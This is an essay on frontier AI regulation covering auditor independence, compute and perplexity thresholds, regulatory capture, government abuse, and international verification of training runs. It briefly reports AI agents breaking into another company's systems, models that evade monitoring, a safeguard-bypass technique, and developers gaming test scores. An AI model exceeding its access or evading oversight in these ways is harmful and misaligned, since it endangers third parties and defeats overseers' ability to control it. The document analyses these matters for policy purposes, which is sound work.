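The statistical evidence from accounting is mixed. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found that companies that bought more consulting from their auditors were more likely to report profits that just met or beat analysts' forecasts, a possible sign of manipulated accounts. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found that higher consulting fees did not make auditors less willing to warn that a struggling client might fail. One explanation is that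 auditors' concern for their reputation and fear of lawsuits can outweigh a fee. Those pressures will be weaker in AI if the law shields verifiers from nearly all lawsuits, as the FRONTIER Act would.

The best experiment is on pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random group of factories, the regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had a second team repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

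The experiment strongly supports Anthropic's suggestion that an agency could assign and pay developers' evaluators in much the same way. But it changed several things at once, and the repeat measurements may have mattered as much as the money. A second team can put a probe in the same chimney and expect a similar reading, but AI evaluators have no equally settled measurement to repeat, so a lenient evaluator would be harder to catch.

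### New York City's hiring law

A law that requires audits can still result in very few published ones. New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. Employers that use certain software to screen job applicants must have a recent independent bias audit, publish a summary of it, and tell applicants about the software. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants.

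Most of the other employers may not have broken the law. The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own software does. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or was exempt. The city's checks were also lax. In December 2025 New York's state comptroller reported that the responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's own auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

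There are too few frontier developers for any of them to go unnoticed like this. But they could use the same kind of loophole, as they already can with California's definition of a reportable incident. An audit law works better if the company has no say in whether the law applies to it.

### Why compute thresholds go out of date

Compute thresholds were supposed to take that decision away from the developer. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains why lawmakers liked them. For several years, models improved fairly predictably as developers used more computation and data in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Large training runs also needed scarce chips that few companies could afford. A regulator could therefore guess, before anyone had tested them, which models would be powerful.

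That link has weakened partly because models such as o1 also use computation while answering, which a training threshold does not count. Caputo doubts that the EU AI Act's wording, which refers to the cumulative compute used for training, can be read to include it.

Better algorithms are the other reason. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a level of performance that took 10^26 operations to reach at the start of 2024 would take about an eighth as many two years later, well below California's threshold.

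Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. If he counts operations as California does, these models are exempt from the state's requirement to publish a report with each new frontier model. Anthropic may publish the reports anyway, but the law was meant to make that compulsory.

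Lawmakers could lower the threshold every year, but it would then cover more and more small developers. The EU has a better fallback, since the Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk because of what it can do. But officials then have to evaluate the model, and compute thresholds were attractive because they avoided this. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a threshold based on what a company spends, which would keep the large developers covered however efficient their training became.

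### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by a different measure, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model always gives the correct next token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as though it were guessing among four equally likely options. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

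Unlike a compute threshold, a perplexity limit still applies if better algorithms let a developer reach the same score with a tenth of the computation. Pachocki expects major new abilities to appear when the loss falls to about 0.68 to 0.7, which is a perplexity of about 2 if he uses natural logarithms, but he does not know what those abilities will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit and not to cross it until they reach a specific safety milestone, such as a successor to the software that now monitors models' written reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that on 30 November Altman and Brockman called for agreed limits of this kind.

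OpenAI also published its own scores, which gave rivals useful information. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra welcomed the publication and called perplexity a natural basis for limits.

Perplexity scores from different companies are hard to compare because their models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give the correct next word a probability of one in four. The model that treats the word as one token has a perplexity of 4. The model that splits it into two tokens, giving each a probability of one half, has a perplexity per token of 2, although it predicts the word no better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a comparison that ignored this would put Anthropic much closer to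 any limit. Measuring every model per character on the same text would largely solve the problem, and OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for the difference would not be hard.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three problems with using it as a limit.

Loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Mowshowitz sees the same pattern in OpenAI's figures, which show little difference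 in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Pretraining has improved quickly again since then, so a limit on loss would be more effective now than in 2024.

The second problem is that developers could easily cheat. Under a limit, a company wants its model to score worse than it deserves, the reverse of its incentive on most tests. It could, for instance, train the model on less of the kind of text the regulator uses to measure loss. The model would then predict that text badly but be just as good at hacking. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate cheating would be easy, but thinks most other plausible measures would be even easier to game.

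Finally, Kaplan objects that limiting only pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan works for OpenAI's closest rival, but his figures make the first objection hard to dismiss. The objection applies only to using perplexity alone, and Pachocki had proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan would add a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but developers can measure most of them only once the model exists. Developers can forecast loss before a training run and track it during the run, so a limit meant to stop dangerous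 training in time probably needs some measure like loss, with the others as a check.

Nobody has shown what score on any of these measures would be dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development whom Mowshowitz quotes, observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. Any limit will therefore be partly a guess, as SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations was.

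### Inspection that catches only some dangers

A test that is too weak to certify a model can still change how a developer behaves. Suppose a developer knows of a flaw that would cost $50 million to fix, and would lose $500 million if an inspector found the flaw and delayed the release. Even if the inspector finds only one flaw in five, the developer's expected loss from leaving the flaw in is $100 million, so the developer pays for the fix. But in the example with 1,000 models, if a test caught only a fifth of the dangerous ones, a pass would lower the chance that a model is dangerous only from 5% to about 4.5%.

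Evidence from other industries supports this. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared Californian workplaces chosen at random for inspection with similar ones that were not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces, although the inspectors surely did not find every hazard. There is also some evidence for AI. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers found safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

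Deterrence works only on dangers that the developer knows about or would find if it looked, so it does little about an ability that surprises everyone. It also requires a penalty. The Californian inspectors could fine employers and order them to fix hazards, but OpenAI's blueprint would let a developer publish a reply and release the model anyway, so the developer would risk much less than $500 million.

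A pass can also make people less careful. Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" in accounting, where the public believes an audit guarantees there is no fraud, but auditors promise much less. If a pass lowers a model's chance of being dangerous from 5% to 1.2%, but leads hospitals and banks to rely on the model five times as much, the expected harm could go up. An auditor could reduce this risk by publishing, with each pass, an estimate of how many dangerous models the test would miss. For most of the dangers people worry about with frontier AI, no auditor can yet make that estimate with any confidence.

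## Capture by companies and abuse by governments

Some opponents of oversight accept that frontier AI is dangerous but do not trust the overseer. They fear that companies will bend the rules or the regulator to serve their own interests, known as regulatory capture, or that politicians will use oversight powers to reward friends and punish critics. It is hard to guard against both. If companies can easily challenge a regulator in court, politicians will find it harder to misuse, but companies will find it easier to weaken.

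### Stigler's theory

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually seek regulation and get it in a form that suits them, because a government can do things for a company that the company can't do for itself, such as keeping out competitors. Voters rarely stop this because each of them loses too little to object. If a rule costs each of 300 million people $1 a year and the money goes to five companies, each company gains $60 million a year, enough to pay for a great deal of lobbying.

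One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly between American states. It had admitted no new major airline since Congress created it in 1938. Congress ended those controls in 1978 even though most airlines wanted to keep them, so even a captured regulator may not protect an industry forever.

### What AI policy experts fear

Capture can also produce weak rules or none. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues define capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. This definition excludes bad policies that companies had no part in, which are ordinary mistakes, and good policies that companies persuaded officials to adopt.

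In January and February 2024, researchers held 17 anonymous interviews with experts from government, universities, think tanks and campaign groups, mostly in the United States. They showed each expert a list of ways companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it (of 17) |
| --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems officials discuss | 15 |
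| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing the information that officials receive | 9 |
| The prestige of AI companies and their leaders | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. A majority worried that capture would lead to rules that were too weak, while Stigler's theory mainly concerns rules that are too strict for newcomers. The study is good evidence of what informed outsiders suspected in early 2024, but it can't measure how much influence companies actually had. The researchers also invited nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time.

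Staff moving between companies and regulators did not make the top six, but the field is small enough for it to matter. An official who hopes to work for OpenAI has a reason not to annoy it. Making officials wait a year or two after leaving before they join a company would help, but it would also deter some of the few people qualified for the job.

### Boeing's checks on the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long relied on manufacturers' employees to do some of its checking, because it lacks the engineers to inspect every part of an aircraft. By the late 2010s about 1,500 Boeing employees had a role in this work, and fewer than 50 FAA officials oversaw them.

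Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was too high. Faulty readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, which crashed and killed 346 people. A 2020 investigation by the US House transportation committee found that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software, long enough to lose the aircraft. Several Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew this, but none of them told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey of such employees, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure.

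The FAA's conduct was also poor. Its managers had overruled their own specialists on other safety questions at Boeing's request. After the first crash, the agency estimated that the software could cause about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet if it wasn't corrected, yet it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

Only some of this is capture. Boeing misled the FAA about the software, and a regulator can be deceived without being captured. In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the United States. The managers who overruled their specialists fit Wei and colleagues' definition of capture much better. The safety record under delegation had also been very good, with no passenger deaths in accidents on scheduled American airlines between February 2009 and April 2018.

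The internal teams under the White House accord resemble the Boeing employees who did safety checks for the FAA, except that no agency supervises them. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would at least work for separate firms. Even so, the Commerce Department would need specialists who could tell when a verifier had missed something, and managers who listened to them. After the crashes, Congress still let the FAA delegate checks to manufacturers' employees, but it required the FAA to approve each of those employees and barred manufacturers from interfering with them. An AI law could adopt both rules with little added burden.

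### The brokers' self-regulator

Demis Hassabis's proposed industry body for AI would be funded mainly by its members' fees, like FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator. In July 2026 he wrote that its funding would "likely mostly come from industry", according to *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, a critical newsletter from Tech Trenches. FINRA's members paid it $958.8 million in regulatory fees in 2024, out of operating revenue of $1.62 billion.

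Tech Trenches also cites the law professor Andrew Tuch, who read every FINRA disciplinary case from 2008 to 2013. FINRA's rules cover investment bankers, but Tuch found that it had punished only 18 of them, and none of those cases concerned advice on a public merger or a registered share offering. He called the self-regulation of investment bankers a failure.

That is a serious gap, but the fees may not have caused it. FINRA devotes much of its attention to ordinary investors' dealings with their brokers, and it bars brokers from the industry every year. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, missed Bernard Madoff's fraud for years despite detailed tips. National banks also pay for their own supervision. Fees are probably most dangerous when a company can withhold them or pay them to a more lenient overseer instead, and a broker who deals with the public can do neither.

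Hassabis would also have developers help design the early tests, and the body would "eventually" build secret tests of its own. This looks like a bigger weakness than the funding, because a developer that knows the test questions can train its model to pass. The newsletter proposes independent tests from the first day, public funding, and a public procedure for changing the threshold at which the rules apply.

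### Small firms and open-weight models

Safety rules can protect large companies even when honest officials apply them, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A compliance team that costs $3 million a year is a small expense for the developers that California's law fully covers, but would take 30% of revenue at a company that earns $10 million. Cédric O, a co-founder of the French developer Mistral, made this kind of argument against the EU AI Act when his company had about 20 people.

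The usual reply is to exempt smaller firms, as California's law and the FRONTIER Act mostly do. Tech Trenches objects that the exemption lasts only until a start-up succeeds. It also expects thresholds to reach ever smaller firms, because the computation needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. That criticism is fair for thresholds based on ability, but much less so for those based on spending.

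Size exemptions give less protection to large developers that publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall a downloaded model, so an agency that could suspend other models after release would have to be stricter with an open one before release. While the developer waited for the agency's decision, the agency could not stop a foreign developer from publishing a similar model.

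In July 2026 Nvidia organised an open letter against restrictions on open-weight models. According to Masnick (2026), who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, OpenAI and Google signed only after people noticed their absence, and Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign. He argues that Anthropic says it opposes a ban on open models but wants to prohibit whatever makes them good.

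Developers that sell access to closed models would gain from restrictions on open ones, so their warnings about open models deserve extra scrutiny. Nvidia's assurances do too, because it sells chips to people who run open models. The danger can still be real, since the same freedom that lets a small firm adapt an open model to its needs lets a criminal remove the model's safeguards.

### Lobbying and campaign money

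The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. In 2025 Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying on all subjects, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each.

Campaign spending is larger. Leading the Future, a political fund that wants light national rules instead of state laws, had raised about $125 million by the start of 2026. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The New York Times reported in February that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections. Anthropic gave $20 million that month to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

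These commitments were made early in an election year, so they understate what each side eventually spent. They show that the companies disagree and that opponents of strict rules began with much more money. This fits the interviewees' fear of weak regulation better than it fits Stigler's theory.

### Companies that ask to be regulated

In October 2025 David Sacks, who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Axios reported that he also called Amodei's November 2026 plan regulatory capture. Other conservatives were suspicious. In *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026), the Patriot Post asks who would benefit most from Amodei's rules, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" for them outside Anthropic.

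Critics on the left also distrust the companies. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying no regulation is needed, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

These critics gained an example on 16 October 2026, when Politico published a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had shown to congressional offices. In June the company had urged Congress not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal one, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*. The draft would have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and many safety advocates thought it far from rigorous.

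In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, outside evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give the department's view no special weight. The court would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not mention the harm of leaving the model available. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the model would have to pose an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

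Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, escaped models and automated research. He attributes the draft's weaknesses to a company trying to protect itself after a capricious government targeted it.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put the company's June framework into legal language and left out other things the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that a company that circulates a bill is telling people what it is asking for. Amodei conceded more in a 7 December post, which 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) translated in full. He accepted that the draft went too far in overriding state laws and should not have looked like a complete bill, and admitted that he had not read it. He promised that Anthropic would support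 laws that let states set stricter rules.

Sacks accuses Anthropic of wanting rules that are too strict for its rivals, while Hashim accuses it of wanting rules too weak to constrain the company itself. A single law could have both faults if it demanded expensive paperwork from everyone and made it almost impossible to stop a model. The leaked draft fits Hashim's charge better. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected evaluators under the draft to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits, which would do little to keep rivals out of the market.

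Amodei defends himself against the charge of capture mainly by arguing that other large companies have fought these laws. In the same post, he recalls that they disliked SB 1047 far more than they dislike ordinary legislation, and that SB 53's sponsor had to keep compromising until at least one large developer besides Anthropic would stay neutral. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a similar split in Massachusetts, over a proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months.

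Most established companies have opposed strict rules, which is good evidence against a joint plan to use such rules to shut out newcomers. Anthropic could still be seeking an advantage, because a rule can cost every company money and still help the one that can follow it most cheaply, and Anthropic already employs many people who do the required work. Some of those who allege capture also stand to gain. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies, including Andreessen Horowitz, whose complaints about capture serve their own business. Motives are a poor guide to judging a bill, and it is more useful to ask whom it exempts, who writes the tests and who can stop a model.

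### The Pentagon's blacklist

A government that oversees AI may also be a customer with its own plans for using it. On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain. The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* attributes these actions to Anthropic's refusal to drop its contract limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

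Anthropic sued, and on 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled the designation unlawful. She found that the government had violated the company's rights to free speech and due process, and wrote that national security was "not a blank check" for punishing critics. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she also noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic, which made little sense if it feared sabotage.

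The victory was incomplete because Lin's ruling left a second designation standing, as Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026) point out in *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"*. Hegseth had relied on two laws, as AEI explains in an essay on the case, and challenges under the second go to an appeals court in Washington. In April that court refused to suspend the designation, although it thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026)). At a hearing in May, two of the three judges doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

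Hegseth did not need an AI safety law to do any of this, so rejecting such laws would not prevent a repeat. But a licensing authority could close the company, which is a stronger threat than the Pentagon's power to take away government business.

The dispute also shows why one government should not have unchecked control over the strongest models. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on surveillance and weapons, so it would have been a poor judge of whether those limits were necessary. A law could reduce this conflict of interest by putting an agency that doesn't buy or use the models in charge of approvals. Government ownership would create a similar conflict, and Tech Trenches mentions reported talks about the government taking a stake in OpenAI.

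### Secret reasons and secret criteria

When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, Anthropic complied but objected to how the government handled the matter, according to Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*. Masnick (2026) reports that a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards triggered the restriction, and that Amazon alerted the government. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, but it also trains competing models.

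Amazon may simply have reported a real danger, and no one has shown that the restriction was revenge for the contract dispute. But because the order came in a secret letter, outsiders had no good way to tell whether it was a security measure, a favour or retaliation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks" when he withdrew the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

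Anthropic still wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models, under a law that required a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026)). Some investors had warned for years that President Biden would kill powerful AI models, and Masnick was struck by how calmly they took the shutdown.

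The federal review of new models raises the same problem. The Next Web reported that its cyber tests and the threshold for coverage are classified, but that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic saw a draft. Smaller developers had no such chance to prepare or object. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) predicts that the arrangement will favour the largest companies, which already have security teams and people who deal with government. Secrecy can thus lead to capture and abuse at the same time. There is a good reason to hide the test questions, since developers could otherwise train for them. But that doesn't justify hiding which models the review covers or what happens when its time runs out, a question also raised in Tech Policy Press.

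Vague criteria could let officials control models' output. China's pre-release checks already concentrate on content. In the United States, a July 2025 order on "woke AI" directed agencies to buy only language models that met the administration's standard of ideological neutrality. That order covers only government purchases, but an agency that could refuse any model as harmful to the public could apply the same pressure to models that everyone uses.

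### What the safeguards cost in speed

| Safeguard | What it makes harder | Cost in speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow legal grounds | Blocking a model over its opinions or its maker's politics | Little for listed dangers, but new ones must wait for a new law |
| Published reasons | Hiding a favour or a grudge | Perhaps a few days, plus time to remove details useful to attackers |
| Appeal after an order | Keeping an unjustified order in force | None for officials, possibly months for a developer |
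| Court approval before an order | Acting without evidence | Days or weeks in which a dangerous model stays available |
| Several evaluators | Putting pressure on one official or auditor | As long as the slowest evaluator takes |

Appeals can be slow enough to make a victory nearly worthless. Anthropic waited six months for its final judgment, although a temporary order protected it from part of the ban after the first month. Larch, the invented developer, earns about $5.5 million a day. If a wrongful restriction stopped all of that income, Larch would lose about $100 million over 18 days, the length of the June restrictions, and about $1 billion over six months.

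Using several evaluators could improve decisions and prevent abuse. Suppose each of three evaluators catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, and the agency may block a model only if at least two of them flag it. If their errors are independent, the agency would catch about 90% of dangerous models and wrongly block fewer than 3% of safe ones. An official who wanted to punish a company would have to corrupt two evaluators. These benefits would be smaller if the evaluators shared methods or clients.

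The sharpest disagreement is about whether officials should need a court's permission before they act. In his December post, Amodei argued that agencies with wide discretion often approve things too easily because nobody makes them work carefully, and that agencies tend to be stricter when they must justify themselves to a court. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had wide discretion and did not use it in time, which gives his argument some support. But an agency also has to justify itself if the court hears the case after the order. If a model might help someone make a biological weapon, officials could issue an emergency order that lapses unless a judge confirms it within, say, two weeks. The agency would still have most of the same reason to work carefully, and the model would not stay available during the court case. Congress would have to keep officials from simply renewing the order,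 and tell judges to examine the evidence even when the government invokes national security.

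## Rivals abroad and the problem of verification

Courts and regulators can act only on developers within their reach. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act tomorrow, DeepSeek could carry on training models in China as before. Many opponents of binding rules think this settles the matter, including some who accept that frontier AI is dangerous. Their argument has three steps:

1. Other states will not stop building more capable AI.
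2. If they promised to stop, nobody could check whether they had.
3. So national rules only hand the lead to less careful developers abroad.

Companies in one country have a similar problem with one another, but their government can fine any that cheat, and nobody can do that to the United States or China.

### Koonin's three constraints

Koonin gives the fullest version of the argument. He thinks three features of AI limit what any international rule can achieve. The first is that AI work is hard to detect.

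| Work | What it needs | What outsiders can look for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons | Enrichment plants, reactors, uranium or plutonium | Large buildings, tremors from tests, traces in the air, shipments of material |
| Biological weapons | A good laboratory, expertise, pathogens or synthetic DNA | Suspicious DNA orders, large trials on animals or people, a state vaccinating its own population |
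| AI | Chips on general sale and published methods | In Koonin's view, nothing distinctive |

The International Atomic Energy Agency can do its job because its inspectors can visit plants and count materials, although Iraq, North Korea and Libya all evaded it for a time. A data centre that trains a language model differs only in degree from one that forecasts the weather, and anyone who has the finished model can copy it in seconds. Koonin adds that AI is making biological weapons harder to detect, because it can help design dangerous sequences that screening databases don't recognise.

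The second constraint is self-interest. Koonin thinks governments keep agreements that demand little of them and break the others. He points to the climate agreements made at Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris, after which some countries withdrew, quietly changed their targets, or reported compliance while their emissions rose. The temptation to cheat would be greater with AI because it brings military power as well as money. He also expects the burden to fall mostly on democracies with open research and independent courts, which would actually comply, while authoritarian states could treat compliance as optional.

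The third constraint, AI's usefulness, would apply even to a treaty that every government signed. Most countries gave up little in daily life by not building nuclear weapons. Limits on AI could slow drug discovery and make weather forecasts worse, and Koonin expects doctors, farmers and programmers to press their governments until the limits end.

He concludes that the United States should try to stay at the frontier. Slowing only Western developers would be "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution". He also does not think bank-style supervision would restrain a developer that found it intolerable. A bank needs a charter and access to the central bank, but an AI company could move abroad or publish its models.

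### Hiding a training run

Whether anyone can detect a violation depends on what the violator is trying to build. Koonin's example of an undetectable project is a 70-billion-parameter model trained on rented computers. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^24 operations, which 1,000 good chips could do in six months. He is right that outsiders would struggle to notice a project of this size.

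The largest training systems are much harder to hide. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that they contain more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and use as much power as a medium-sized city. Satellites can photograph the buildings, and only a few factories can make the chips.

This reply gets weaker as algorithms improve. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) assume in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. The table starts with a model that needs 10^26 operations today and uses a speed of 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for each chip, which is reasonable for Nvidia's H100.

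| Chips | Training time today | Same ability after two years | Same ability after four years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 3 days | 9 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 months | 32 days | 4 days |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 11 months | 5 weeks |

The frontier would also have advanced after four years, so inspectors could probably still see who was in the lead, but they would find it much harder to enforce a permanent ceiling. Kaplan reported that some of Anthropic's frontier models already used less computation than this.

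A cheat could also divide the work among many small sites. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on computers spread over three continents. The training run used less than a thousandth of 10^26 operations, and a frontier model would have to pass far more data between sites, but the methods are improving. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out because most of the work is generating answers to practice problems, which looks much like serving customers from the outside. Splitting up a project hides it from satellites, but someone with good records of who bought the chips could still detect it.

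A trusted way for states to check on each other could be one of the most important means of reducing the risks of frontier AI, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). A report from Oxford, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), finds that checking AI work in data centres looks possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. One scheme needs special hardware in each data centre to record what the chips did, and a separate data centre that both sides have inspected. The separate data centre could repeat a sample of the work and report only whether it matched what the developer had declared, so that neither side learned the other's secrets.

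No government has yet installed such a system, so the claim that nobody can check is true for now. It will probably remain true for small projects and copied models, but that could change for large data centres.

### China's rules and the September summit

China's government is willing to regulate its own AI companies. Its 2023 rules require a security assessment before some public releases, and an amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for closer monitoring of AI risks and stronger safety supervision. But neither limits how capable a model may become, and the release checks mostly protect the government's control over information.

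President Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that it must develop under human control (ChinaTechNews, *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026). Xi's statement commits him to very little, but it makes it harder to assume that China's government is less worried about AI than the US government.

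The US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the new working groups could stop problems from escalating.

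In November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that, besides the alert channel, the two governments planned to share good practice in testing advanced models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly. But by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

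The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, though it sets no limits. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, the Chinese government might mistake it for an attack by the US government. A quick explanation would help, but US officials might not have one, since no federal law clearly requires a developer to report such an incident. A domestic reporting requirement would make the channel more useful.

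The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants the United States to use the dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability and to prepare ways of verifying them. This would be a step towards agreed limits, but agreement would still be far off.

Koonin's climate comparison may also make China's incentives look worse than they are. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost and shares the benefit with everyone, but a country that builds AI it can't control endangers itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, draws a similar contrast with nuclear weapons in an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). A government has little reason to fear that its own missiles will turn on it. If leaders believed that their AI might, they would want to stop as long as their rival stopped too. Trump does not seem to believe this, so the first step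 of the objection describes the governments of 2026 fairly well, but it is less reliable as a prediction of how they would behave after a serious accident.

### How much of a lead a delay uses up

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) disputes what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the idea that a country makes itself safer by dropping its safety rules. He says this idea rests on three assumptions: that a lead gained by speed will last, that rules greatly slow developers down, and that being ahead without safeguards improves security.

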